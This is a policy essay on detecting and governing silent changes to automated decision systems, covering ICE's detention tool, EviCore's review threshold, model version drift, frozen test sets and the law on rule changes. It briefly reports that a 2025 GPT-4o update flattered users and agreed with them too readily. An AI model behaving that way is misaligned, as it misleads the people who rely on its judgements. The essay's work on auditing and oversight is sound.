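A reviewer who sees one case at a time will rarely notice an unannounced change to the decision rule, because an applicant denied under the new rule looks like any other denied applicant. Counting cases doesn't help one reviewer much either. Suppose the software's denial rate rises from 20% to 21%, and a reviewer sees 40 cases a day. To have a four in five chance of detecting the rise with a standard statistical test, she would need about 25,500 cases from before the change and as many from after it. Each set would take her more than two and a half years. An organisation that decides 100,000 cases a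 month collects that many in about eight days, so someone who watches the totals could detect the rise much sooner if the mix of cases stayed the same.

### The immigration tool that stopped recommending release

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it wants to deport, an officer decides whether to detain that person until an immigration judge can consider the case. Since 2013 officers have consulted the Risk Classification Assessment, a program that rates how likely the person is to abscond or endanger the public. Hellerstein (2020), the federal judge in a lawsuit by detainees in New York, writes in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* that the program could at first recommend release, release on bond, detention without bond or referral to a supervisor.

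ICE removed the bond option in 2015, according to government data described by The Intercept (2020). In early June 2017 it removed the recommendation to release. The Daily Beast's *Is ICE’s ‘Risk Tool’ Sentencing Innocents to COVID-19 Death?* reports that an ICE spokesman confirmed the 2017 change to Reuters in 2018 and said officers could always override a recommendation to detain.

The detainees' lawyers later found that ICE had apparently changed the scoring too. A total of 10 points put a person in the high-risk category. Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues (2020), in *Petitioners’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary*, compare the points for entering the country unlawfully:

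| Date of unlawful entry | Points before June 2017 | Points afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | 0 | 14 |
| Unknown | 1 | 14 |
| After 2014 | 14 | 14 |

Someone who crossed the border in 2005 and had lived quietly in New York since then would have moved into the high-risk category because of this factor alone.

ICE told its field offices about the change by email, saying that the tool's recommendations would now comply with that year's executive orders on immigration enforcement. The people it arrested received a notice of the custody decision, but they would not have learned from it that the software could no longer recommend release. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had to sue ICE to get the data that exposed the fall in releases, according to *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022) by The Bronx Defenders, which represented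 the detainees together with the NYCLU. Evans and Koulish (2020) were the first outside the government to publish the tool's method, in *Manipulating Risk*.

David Hausman, who analysed the data for the detainees, calculated what happened at the New York field office:

| Group and outcome | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: released | 16% | Under 2% |
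| Everyone: bond set | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| Rated low risk: released | 40% | 3% |
| Rated low risk: bond set | 7% | 1% |

If the lawyers are right about the scoring, a low rating became harder to get after the change. The people who still got one should, if anything, have posed less risk than those rated low-risk before it, yet ICE detained nearly all of them.

ICE denied having a policy against release and said its officers considered each person individually. It said that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved someone with a conviction or pending charge. A jump in that share in 2017 would have been a good answer, but Hellerstein noted that ICE didn't claim there had been one, and that arrests of people without a criminal background had increased. He relied mainly on the outcome data, without a document setting out the policy, to find that the detainees were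 likely to prove that an unannounced no-release policy existed.

The software probably accounts for only part of the fall in releases in New York. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, looked for a sudden break in outcomes on the date of the change, which helps to exclude slower trends. He found that the chance of release, with or without bond, dropped from about 10% to about 5%. ICE had also made the tool refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors, and the tool now recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. Hausman couldn't separate the effect of the new scores from that of the missing recommendation.

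Officers who had received an email about the new software did little to compensate for the change, which is the most worrying part for anyone relying on human review. Previously, they had overridden well over half of the recommendations to release but almost none of those to detain. Afterwards they overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to release. Hausman suggests that the officers' weak response might reflect their lack of independence, since they answer to the managers who changed the tool.

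In March 2020 Hellerstein ordered the New York office to stop using release practices stricter than those before 6 June 2017. That November, an ICE official testified that the office still used the altered tool and had changed its procedure only by adding a worksheet for recording reasons. In a 2022 settlement, ICE agreed to consider release in every case. Newsday reports that Hellerstein ruled in 2025 that ICE was violating the settlement. Between March 2022 and February 2025, the office released 0.8% of people and set bond for another 0.4%.

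### EviCore's dial

EviCore, which Cigna owns, decides prior authorization requests for more than 100 insurers, whose plans cover about 100 million people. Its algorithm scores each request by how likely it is to be approved. The algorithm can approve requests by itself and sends the rest to nurses and doctors. Only a doctor can deny a request.

Five former employees told ProPublica that EviCore could raise or lower the score a request needed for automatic approval, a setting some insiders called "the dial". Sending only requests that scored below 75% to review would lead to fewer denials than reviewing everything below 95%. Former employees said that some insurers asked for plans with more review, and that EviCore lowered the threshold when doctors or employers complained about refusals. They also said EviCore sometimes adjusted the threshold without telling the insurers, whose names were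 on the decision letters, when it wasn't saving them enough money to justify its contracts.

Some of EviCore's contracts let it keep part of what it saves, which gives it a reason to send more requests to doctors for review. Cigna replied that EviCore uses algorithms only to speed up approvals, follows the same medical guidelines for every client, and keeps the teams that develop algorithms separate from the reviewers. A company could do all of this and still change the threshold for review, since doctors who see more requests can issue more denials under the same guidelines. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that changing the amount of manual review didn't appear to violate any standards, though he found the financial incentives troubling.

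Moving a review threshold changes fewer outcomes than moving a threshold that decides cases directly. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 requests score between the old and new thresholds, and that doctors deny 15% of them. Moving the review threshold adds 750 denials, while moving a threshold for automatic denial would add 5,000.

An unannounced change to the threshold can also make the doctors look more lenient. In the earlier routing example, total denials rose from 60 to 90, but the share of reviewed requests that doctors denied fell from 30% to 22.5%. An auditor should therefore track the share of all requests that the software approves automatically for each type of treatment. If that share drops from 80% to 60% in a week and the requests haven't changed, somebody has probably moved the threshold.

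### A new language model behind the same name

An organisation that uses a language model to read files or draft decisions usually rents it from a supplier, which can change the model remotely. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made an early measurement of such a change in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, putting the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They first reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

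The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in Chen and colleagues' test was prime. A model that had switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would show the same drop in accuracy without having lost any skill. When Chen and colleagues added numbers that weren't prime, the accuracy figures became 84% and 51%, and a model that gave the same answer every time would score 50%. An insurer that tested its software only on valid claims could make the same mistake, so a test set needs cases that should fail as well as cases that should pass.

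OpenAI told developers that the name "gpt-4" would soon point to the June version. A loan applicant whose lender used that name would have had no reason to see the announcement.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said its routine tests had looked good, although some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. In an appeals office, a model with this fault might summarise every file in favour of whoever wrote the most recent letter.

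A system's behaviour can change even if the model doesn't. In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described three infrastructure faults that had intermittently made Claude's answers worse. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Anthropic said its evaluations hadn't captured the problem users were reporting. None of these episodes shows how many decisions about people changed, but they do show that a supplier's tests can miss a change that matters to its customers.

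By 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic let developers choose a fixed version of a model, usually called a snapshot, instead of a name that switches to each new release. An organisation that uses a model for decisions should use a fixed version and log it with every case. A caseworker who pastes files into a consumer chat app generally can't choose one. Fixing the version doesn't prevent changes to the organisation's own instructions, or faults like the ones Anthropic described. Suppliers also eventually retire old versions. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice, which is enough time to run the same cases through the old and new versions before switching.

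### Comparing versions on a frozen test set

A frozen test set is a fixed collection of cases that an auditor runs through every version of a system to compare the outcomes. The auditor can build one from past files, saving all the data as it stood on the day of the decision, including any score from another company. The cases should pass through the same settings and routing as live ones, with letters and payments switched off. The auditor then stores each score, route and outcome.

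Suppose an insurer runs 10,000 cases through its old and new versions:

| | New version approves | New version denies |
|---|---|---|
| Old version approved | 7,740 | 260 |
| Old version denied | 140 | 1,860 |

The denial rate has risen from 20% to 21.2%. To judge whether the shift could be chance, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no results and ignores the cases that didn't change. Write *p* for the number that moved from approval to denial and *q* for the number that moved the other way. The test statistic is

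(*p* − *q*)² / (*p* + *q*) = (260 − 140)² / (260 + 140) = 36.

If the new version were no stricter than the old one, each changed case would be equally likely to move in either direction. A result above 3.84 would then occur about one time in 20, and a result of 36 or more about twice in a billion, so 36 is strong evidence that the new version is stricter. Comparing the denial rates of two separate samples of 10,000 cases would be much less sensitive, because the samples would contain different people. The same rise from 20% to 21.2% would give only about 4.4 on the equivalent test.

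Now suppose that 200 cases move each way. The test gives zero and the denial rate stays at 20%, but the insurer treats 400 people differently. The auditor should therefore always report the number of changed outcomes as well as the test result.

The 400 changes may also follow a pattern that doesn't show in the total. If 150 of the 200 new denials but only 50 of the 200 new approvals involve rural patients, the new version has become stricter for rural patients and more lenient for everyone else. McNemar's test statistic is 50 for each group.

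A fixed list or ordinary scoring formula always gives the same answer for the same file, so if the outcome changes in even one case, something in the system has changed. A language model may randomly give different answers to the same file, so the auditor should run the old version twice on the same files before installing the new one.

Suppose those two runs disagree in 300 cases, about 150 each way. Most of the 400 differences in the second example could then be random, because an unchanged model would have produced around 300 of them. Random variation can't easily explain the first example, since it would tend to move similar numbers in each direction. To find who the update affected, the auditor can run each case whose outcome changed ten times on each version. The update almost certainly affected a case that the old version never denies and the new one denies nine times, but it may not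 have affected one where denials rise from four to six. The 300 disagreements are also a finding, because they mean 3% of people could get a different outcome by submitting the same file again.

The tests need to run on a schedule, because an auditor who tests only when the supplier announces an update will miss unannounced ones. A weekly test with the 3.84 limit would raise two or three false alarms a year if nothing changed. Raising the limit to 10.8 reduces this to about one false alarm in 19 years, but the auditor will then miss more small shifts.

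If an update changes no outcomes in 10,000 randomly chosen cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 0.03% of similar cases, which could still be up to 300 people in a million. For a group with only 50 cases in the set, the same result could miss a change in about 6% of the group's outcomes. The auditor should add more cases from small groups and more with scores near the threshold, where a small change in the rule is most likely to switch the outcome.

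Because the inputs are frozen, the auditor can't use the set to detect that a payroll feed has started leaving out overtime. The auditor can check for this by fetching the data again for some of the same people and periods and comparing it with the saved copy. The auditor should also add new cases as laws, treatments and applicants change, but keep the old ones so that comparisons remain possible.

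A frozen test set can show that outcomes have changed, but not whether they have improved. The 260 new denials might all be claims that the insurer wrongly paid under the old version. Experts can check whether the changes are improvements by reading the 400 changed cases, which takes about 33 hours at five minutes each, compared with 833 hours for the whole set. Their review does not determine whether the insurer needs formal approval for the change.

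An organisation can detect changes to its own settings with less work by logging who changed each threshold, instruction and routing rule, and when. Each night, it can also compute a hash of every file in the decision rule, a short code that changes if the file does, and compare it with the earlier one. These checks don't work for a model on a supplier's servers, and they don't show whether an edit is harmful, so the organisation still needs the test set.

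Such a comparison would have made ICE's change obvious. The new tool would have given a different recommendation in every past case where the old one had recommended release, so 20 such cases would have been plenty.

### What outsiders can detect

People without access to a system can test it by sending it invented applications. A consumer group might invent 20 applicants, request an insurance quote for each every month and record the results. If a silent update affects 5% of applicants and the 20 are typical, the group has a 64% chance of including at least one affected applicant. With 60 applicants the chance is about 95%. The group can improve its chances by finding applicant profiles that only just qualify, because those are the first to be refused if the insurer raises its threshold.

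Resubmitting the same application works best for instant quotes and other systems that respond to hypothetical people. It is much harder with benefits or medical care, where a false application could be illegal. A lender may also count earlier applications against the applicant, and its software may block dozens of similar requests from one address. Even a truthful application repeated a month later differs slightly, because the applicant is older.

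Companies that handle many real applications can look for changes in the decisions on those instead. Stacie Sutter, whose company handles billing for hospitals, told TechTarget that insurers' criteria can change even when providers think they have worked them out, and compared keeping up with them to chasing ghosts. Such a company could track how often each insurer approves the same procedure for patients with the same diagnosis, and look for a sudden drop. But the company sees only its own clients' requests, and it can't tell whether an insurer has moved a threshold, rewritten a guideline or given its doctors new instructions.

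Published totals are weaker evidence. EviCore's quarterly denial rate for cardiac imaging in Vermont's Medicaid programme varied between 6.1% and almost 15%, according to slides ProPublica obtained. That could mean someone was adjusting the rule, but doctors' requests for cardiology scans also fell by 38% in little more than a year. EviCore says doctors order fewer inappropriate tests when they know someone is checking, while doctors say they give up on legitimate ones. Either way, the requests changed, so a change in the denial rate doesn't show that the rule changed. Arkansas requires companies to publish denial rates, but an average over several years would hide an adjustment that lasted two months.

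Dated records of individual cases are far more useful because they let an outsider compare the weeks just before and just after a suspected change, as Hausman did. This comparison works because the mix of people rarely changes overnight. If the date is unknown, the outsider has to search for it, and testing 100 dates will probably turn up a few apparent breaks by chance. A break that appears on the same day in several offices using the same software is more convincing, though a new instruction to staff could also produce it. The NYCLU got such records only by suing. By the time it brought the case over detention in February 2020, ICE had been using the altered tool for more than two and a half years.

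## Deciding when a changed model is a changed rule

When ICE changed its detention software in 2017, it told its field offices by email. A public body that makes a similar change by regulation usually has to publish a draft, explain it and consider the public's objections, a procedure known as notice and comment. A software update can change who qualifies for something without any of these steps.

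American federal law defines a rule broadly enough to cover many model updates. A rule is an agency statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. A new threshold would seem to fit, since it applies to everyone who claims from then on. But agencies don't have to consult the public on interpretative rules, general statements of policy or rules about their own procedure. An agency can therefore argue that its new code is only an interpretation of an existing rule.

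### Policy made by programmers

The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers make policy, usually without meaning to, because they change the substance of rules when they translate them into code. The public can't see or debate the changed rules, and nobody has authorized the programmers to write them.

Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which determined eligibility for Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Another refused food stamps to people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. Some mistakes favoured claimants, such as a rule that gave food stamps to students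 who didn't work the required 20 hours a week.

Citron says the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. She cites a newspaper report of up to 11,000 errors a month, which gives at most 341,000 over about 31 months, so her figure is plausible if she means two or three hundred thousand. A state audit found at least one error in 72% of sampled food stamp applications and 41% of sampled Medicaid cases, though staff could have caused some of those by entering wrong data.

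Colorado's incorrect rules broke the law, so consultation couldn't have made them valid, but it might have exposed them. A lawyer for cancer patients would probably have noticed an income limit that wasn't in the statute. *Technological Due Process* is most persuasive about choices that the law leaves open, where a programmer has to pick one reading and there is no correct version to restore. The later article *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) likewise attributes the erroneous rules in benefits systems mostly to mistakes or inattention.

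Even a form can contain a rule. In 2005, Florida's online benefits application had no option for a relative to apply on a child's behalf, although state law allowed it. Caseworkers couldn't correct this, because there was no other way to apply. Lawyers challenged the form as an invalid rule, and the state agreed to fix it.

A machine learning system may have no translated rule for a lawyer to read. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, quotes a state agency's claim that its AI system "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules. If that is true, the public can learn the rules only by testing the system.

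### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled people on low incomes at home. Nurses used to assess how many hours of care each person needed, until the state's Department of Human Services replaced that method with an algorithm based on "Resource Utilization Groups". Seven recipients sued, alleging that the switch cut hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. In 2017, the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours.

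Arkansas agencies must give at least 30 days' notice before they adopt, amend or repeal a rule, under the statute reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Administrative Procedure Act*. On 14 May 2018 the trial court found that DHS had not properly adopted the rule containing its algorithm. The judge called the algorithm a clear departure from earlier practice, with general applicability and future effect. He barred DHS from using it for anyone until the department adopted it properly.

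Three days later, DHS presented an emergency rule with the same algorithm to a legislative committee, which approved it. Arkansas lets an agency skip notice if it finds, and explains in writing, that federal law or an imminent peril to the public requires quick action. An emergency rule needs legislative approval and generally lasts no longer than 120 days, according to LegalFix's *Section 25-15-204*. The official who signed the justification later testified that she knew of no facts establishing an imminent peril. The trial judge called the emergency "fabricated" and held DHS in contempt of court.

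In *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding. The majority reasoned that the judge had only ordered DHS to adopt the rule properly, and that the emergency procedure was a proper way to do so. Chief Justice Kemp dissented, arguing that the question was whether DHS should have used that procedure at all. The majority's reading is defensible because a court should only punish an agency for disobeying a clear order. But it means that an agency can lose a case about notice and readopt the same algorithm four days later without giving notice.

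DHS had also appealed the ban itself. While that appeal was pending, DHS adopted a new rule and the trial court lifted the ban, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The final ruling that DHS had failed to give proper notice therefore came from a trial court, whose decisions don't bind other courts. The recipients did gain time, and the department eventually had to replace its temporary rule with a permanent one. However, notice and comment only regulates how an agency adopts an algorithm, so the agency may still leave the algorithm unchanged after reading the objections.

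### Advance approval and reassessment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get future changes approved along with the device. A predetermined change control plan describes the modifications the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and their expected impact, as Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing application. Some other modifications still require one, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The FDA issued the current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025, after an earlier final version in December 2024.

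The guidance is for medical devices, but a benefits agency could borrow the idea. The agency's plan might let a supplier retrain a model every three months on newer cases, provided that the factors and threshold stay the same and no more than 1% of outcomes change on a frozen test set. The main weakness is that the supplier and the approving body set the limits, so the people affected may never hear of them. An agency deciding who deserves help may also have no agreed right answer to validate a change against, whereas a medical device maker can usually use a diagnosis.

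The EU AI Act instead requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Changes the provider planned in advance for a system that keeps learning don't count, which is close to the FDA's approach. An organisation that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it can take on the provider's duties, as datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

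These duties, like the Act's oversight rules, start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), so it is uncertain exactly which changes count as substantial.

The Act mainly concerns whether a system remains safe and compliant. If a lender raises its minimum score from 60 to 65, the system may be as accurate and well documented as before and serve the same purpose, even though it refuses thousands more applicants. For most systems used in credit or benefits, the provider also carries out the assessment itself. And the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so it probably doesn't cover Colorado's decision tables or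 Cigna's list.

The table applies each approach to four updates at a public body, assuming that the approach covers the system at all.

| Update | Notice and comment | Advance approval | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a threshold from 60 to 65 | Probably required | Allowed only if the plan covers it | Probably not required |
| Retraining on newer cases by the same method | Unclear | Allowed within the plan's limits | Not required if planned from the start |
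| Using a fraud score to set payments | Probably required | Outside the plan, so needs new approval | Required, because the purpose has changed |
| Adding an illegal income limit by mistake | Nobody announces it | Nobody submits it | Nobody reports it |

The last row describes the Colorado problem. An organisation can't announce a change it doesn't know about, so all three approaches depend on testing the model before and after each update.

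### Customers of private companies

A private insurer or lender doesn't have to consult the public before it changes its software. Its customers depend on what their contracts promise and on the law for that industry.

A contract helps patients when it contains a specific promise. The Lokken plaintiffs can sue UnitedHealth because it stated in its plan documents that physicians would make the decisions. Few contracts promise that a threshold will stay the same, so adjusting one like EviCore's can leave the wording of a patient's policy unchanged.

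Sector-specific laws tend to help people after a refusal. American lenders must give the main reasons for turning an applicant down, and employee health plans must give patients, on request, any internal rule or guideline they relied on for a denial. Neither duty requires the company to say that the rule was different last month. A patient could receive the guideline without learning about the change that sent her request to a doctor, because that change was in a routing setting. The GDPR's right to an explanation, which CK used in Austria, is similarly limited because it concerns the procedure applied to one person's data.

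A business customer, such as an insurer that hires EviCore, could bargain for 30 days' notice of any threshold change, the new threshold's results on its own test cases, and the right to keep the old settings in the meantime. Patients aren't party to that contract, so regulators would have to require something similar for them. A sensible minimum would be a public, dated list of changes that make refusals more likely.

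### Whether approval would delay corrections

Companies and agencies can object that formal approval would let known faults keep harming people while officials consult. A system that makes 11,000 errors a month would make roughly that many more during a 30-day notice period.

Colorado's experience doesn't suggest that consultation usually causes the delay, though. A newspaper reported in May 2005 how the system had treated a cancer survivor, and the state's release notes record the correction in March 2007, nearly 22 months later. Citron blames programmers who put off repairs despite heavy pressure.

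A correction that brings the code back into line with the published rule doesn't change the rule, so it shouldn't need public comment. The agency can install it at once and publish what was wrong. A supplier could abuse this exception by describing almost anything as a fix, so the agency should have to name the published rule that the old code broke. If it can't, the update is a new choice and should go through the normal procedure.

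Corrections can also hurt people. When Colorado fixed its rule on students, some presumably lost food stamps they had been living on. They couldn't expect the state to keep breaking the law in their favour, but before the payments stopped, they could reasonably expect a letter and a chance to show that they did work 20 hours a week.

For real emergencies, an expiry date like Arkansas's 120 days is a good idea, because the agency must then go through the full procedure eventually. An agency should also need evidence of the emergency, which DHS apparently lacked.

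### A materiality test

Consulting on every update would be pointless, so an organisation needs a materiality test to decide which changes matter enough for formal treatment. The test should measure how many outcomes change, which groups lose, and how badly.

Suppose an agency sets home-care hours for 8,000 people and runs all their cases through the old and new versions of its algorithm. The update leaves 7,800 people's hours unchanged, increases them for 120 and reduces them for 80. Half of the 80 are among the 400 recipients with a degenerative illness. The agency had set its limits beforehand:

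| Measure | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People who lose hours | 2% of all recipients | 80 of 8,000, or 1% |
| People who lose hours in any group of 100 or more | 3% of the group | 40 of 400, or 10% |
| People who lose at least a quarter of their hours | 0.1% of all recipients, or 8 people | 20 people |

The update passes on the total but fails the other two measures, and failing any one is enough to make it a changed rule. An agency that looked only at the total, or only at whether more people gained than lost, would have treated the update as routine maintenance. Among recipients without a degenerative illness, only about 0.5% lose hours.

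Gains shouldn't cancel losses, because extra hours for one person don't help another who can no longer get out of bed. If the agency could test only a sample, it should also allow for chance. If 10 of the 100 people in the group lose out, the Wilson interval runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%, so even the low end is above the limit.

The percentages in this example are illustrative, and neither Arkansas law nor the AI Act provides any. Setting such limits means judging how much harm is tolerable, so an accountable person should set and publish them before seeing the results. Decisions about detention or essential care need much tighter limits than decisions about a $350 blood test. If the plaintiffs' figure of a 43% average cut is right, the Arkansas algorithm would have exceeded almost any limit on severity.

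Some changes deserve formal treatment however few people they affect, including a new purpose, a new factor such as postcode, or the removal of a possible outcome. The agency should also compare each update with the last version it announced, not the last one it installed. Otherwise, twelve monthly updates that each reduce hours for 0.3% of people could together reduce them for up to 3.6% without any single update exceeding the 2% limit.

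A change can pass this test and still legally require notice. The test is most useful where the law is vague, and as evidence that the agency considered the question before making the change.

### Keeping enough to reconstruct a decision

Somebody who disputes an old decision needs the rule as it stood when the decision was made. Citron found that the benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and law behind each step of the computer's decision. Colorado did have release notes on its corrections, but these described the system and didn't show which rule decided a particular person's claim.

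For each decision, the organisation should keep:

| Record | Detail needed |
|---|---|
| Version | A stored copy of the model, code and lists, or the supplier's exact snapshot name for a rented model |
| Inputs | The data as the software received it, including scores from other companies |
| Threshold and routing | The settings in force, and who last changed them |
| Instructions | The full text given to a language model, and the guidance given to staff |
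| Output | The score, recommendation and any summary the software wrote |
| Reviewer's view | The screen as displayed, the documents opened, the final decision and the reasons |

Storing the inputs separately matters because a case file that staff later correct won't show what the software used. Even an exact copy of the inputs can mislead. Colorado's caseworkers had to enter fictitious data to work around the system's errors, so their records would show false information even when the payment was correct. A system should let staff override an outcome openly and record the override.

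If the supplier has retired a language model, or the model answers differently when run again, the saved output is the only reliable evidence of what the reviewer saw.

The organisation should test its records by picking old decisions at random and trying to reproduce them. If it tries 20 and reproduces them all, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of its decisions can't be reproduced. If it tries 60 and reproduces them all, that limit falls to about 5%. It should keep the records for at least as long as people can appeal or sue. Because the records contain sensitive data, it should also restrict access to them and delete them afterwards.

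### Reopening earlier cases

Whether an organisation should reopen old decisions after updating a model depends on why it made the change. If it has deliberately adopted a new policy, such as a higher income limit from January, last year's refusals were correct under the old rule. The people it refused can apply again, and it usually has no reason to reopen their old cases.

If the update corrects a fault, the decisions it changes were wrong when the organisation made them, and the organisation should find everyone affected without waiting for appeals. Suppose a fault lasted four months and covered 40,000 decisions. The organisation reruns the stored cases on the corrected version, and 1,200 outcomes change, 900 of which were wrongful refusals. If only 11.5% of the people refused had appealed, as with Medicare Advantage denials, about 100 would have come forward.

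In the other 300 cases the agency had wrongly paid. It should correct future payments after giving notice, but demanding the money back from people who relied on the agency's mistake is much harder to justify. If the money isn't recovered, the cost can fall on the state. A 2007 decision that Citron cites found that Colorado owed the federal government nearly $10.9 million for food stamps it had improperly issued.

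An agency may also have applied a rule that it never properly adopted. Under the Arkansas statute, no rule is valid against anyone until the agency has filed it and made it available for inspection, except against people who actually knew of it. Someone refused under an unpublished threshold therefore has a good argument for a new decision under the previous rule, even if the software worked as intended.

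If the records are too poor to show whether a fault affected a case, the agency should offer a fresh review, since it was responsible for keeping those records. Rerunning stored cases also can't identify people who have no case on file. The Florida relatives whom the online form shut out may have left no application to reopen, so the state would have had to advertise to find them.

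## Choosing which decisions people review

Rerunning old cases on corrected software identifies the people harmed by a known fault. To find other faults, people have to read current decisions, and few organisations can pay them to read every one properly. An organisation can instead have reviewers check every decision briefly, have them concentrate on adverse decisions, uncertain cases or a random sample, or automate fewer decisions.

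### Spending 1,300 hours

Suppose an insurer's software makes 100,000 decisions a month, of which 20,000 are denials, and a proper review takes ten minutes. If each reviewer has 130 hours a month, the insurer would need about 128 reviewers to properly review every decision, or 26 to review every denial. Its ten reviewers have 1,300 hours a month in total, which is enough to properly review 7,800 cases.

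To compare the options, suppose also that 2,000 of the denials (10%) and 800 of the approvals (1%) are wrong.

| Cases the team reviews | Time per case | Wrong denials it sees, out of 2,000 | Wrong approvals it sees, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 47 seconds | 2,000 | 800 |
| All 20,000 denials | 3.9 minutes | 2,000 | 0 |
| 7,800 at random | 10 minutes | 156 | 62 |
| 1,000 at random, then 6,800 of the remaining denials at random | 10 minutes | 700 | 8 |
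| 1,000 at random, then 6,800 denials with high risk scores | 10 minutes | 1,380 | 8 |

For the last row, we assume the insurer has a score that predicts which denials are wrong, and that 20% of the denials it selects using this score are wrong, twice the average rate.

Reviewers won't correct every wrong denial they see, so we can't tell from the table alone whether it's better to read every denial quickly or fewer denials carefully. Suppose that with ten minutes per case, reviewers catch 60% of the errors and wrongly reverse 3% of the correct denials. On the 6,800 high-risk denials, they fix 816 errors and introduce 163, for a net gain of 653. A team that reads all 20,000 denials and also reverses 3% of the correct ones introduces 540 errors. To match that net gain, it must fix 1,193 errors, or about 60% of the total, so its reviewers would have to catch errors as reliably in 3.9 minutes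 per case as in ten.

If the risk score were useless, the hurried team would need a catch rate of only 38%. Even with a good score, it would need 41% if the insurer gave no weight to false overrides. Before choosing, the insurer can use seeded cases to measure its reviewers' catch rate at both speeds.

The law may rule out some of these options. California and Arizona require a qualified person to review every denial based on medical necessity, so an insurer there can't leave 13,000 such denials unread. It has to hire 16 more reviewers or deny fewer claims. In Britain, the ICO's draft guidance treats the unread decisions as solely automated, even if someone reads the others carefully.

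If an organisation reviews only adverse decisions, the cases it checks also depend on how it defines "adverse". A benefits office may pay a family half of what they are owed and record the claim as approved. Recruitment software may rank an applicant 400th without ever recording a rejection. To catch these errors, an organisation has to select cases by their effect on the person rather than by the recorded outcome.

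### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Many systems produce a confidence score with each answer. Having people read the low-scoring answers seems sensible, and it works if wrong answers tend to have low scores.

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested such a rule on 1,200 questions that members of Parliament had put to the British prime minister. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sorted each question into one of 21 policy topics, and Yorke compared its answers with labels from human coders. The test covered eight set-ups of the model, which differed, for instance, in whether they gave it examples or told it to reason before answering. The set-ups were about equally accurate, matching the human label on 68.2% to 70.3% of questions.

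Yorke then counted the answers that scored below 0.99 and would therefore go to a reviewer. The share ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, depending on the set-up. For the insurer above, that would mean between 900 and 41,000 cases a month. At ten minutes each, 41,000 cases would take more than 6,800 hours, and the insurer has 1,300.

In the default set-up, the rule flagged 36% of the answers. The model matched the human label on 83.6% of the unflagged answers and 69.6% of all answers, so the flagged answers contained roughly two-thirds of the errors. When the model had to reason step by step, nearly every score was close to 1, whether or not the answer matched the human label, so the rule flagged only 0.9% of the answers and was almost useless for finding errors.

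The answers and scores are real measurements, but nobody reviewed the flagged answers, so the study gives no catch rate. Yorke also took each score from a fixed point in the model's output, which may come before the final answer when the model reasons first. The step-by-step scores may therefore not measure confidence in the answer at all. An organisation could easily make the same mistake without noticing, because its staff would see only a short review queue.

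Sorting a parliamentary question by topic is also different from deciding a benefit claim, so the percentages may not carry over. An organisation can check its own rule by having experts read a random sample of the cases the rule didn't flag. It should repeat the check after changing the model or its instructions, since either change can affect how many cases reach a reviewer.

Even a well-calibrated score won't expose a fault in the decision rule itself. In Michigan, nothing about the mismatches from wage averaging looked uncertain.

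### How many cases to sample

A random sample can catch this kind of error because every decision has the same chance of selection, however confident the software was. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* random cases include no wrong decisions is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. So if experts read 300 random decisions and all are correct, the organisation can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. For samples of more than about 30, this upper limit is close to 3/*n*, where *n* is the sample size. This is called the rule of three.

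Drug researchers use the same shortcut when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to check how thoroughly anyone looked for the side effect before concluding much from a count of zero. The same applies to reviewing decisions. If the experts would notice only 60% of errors, finding none in 300 cases puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.7%.

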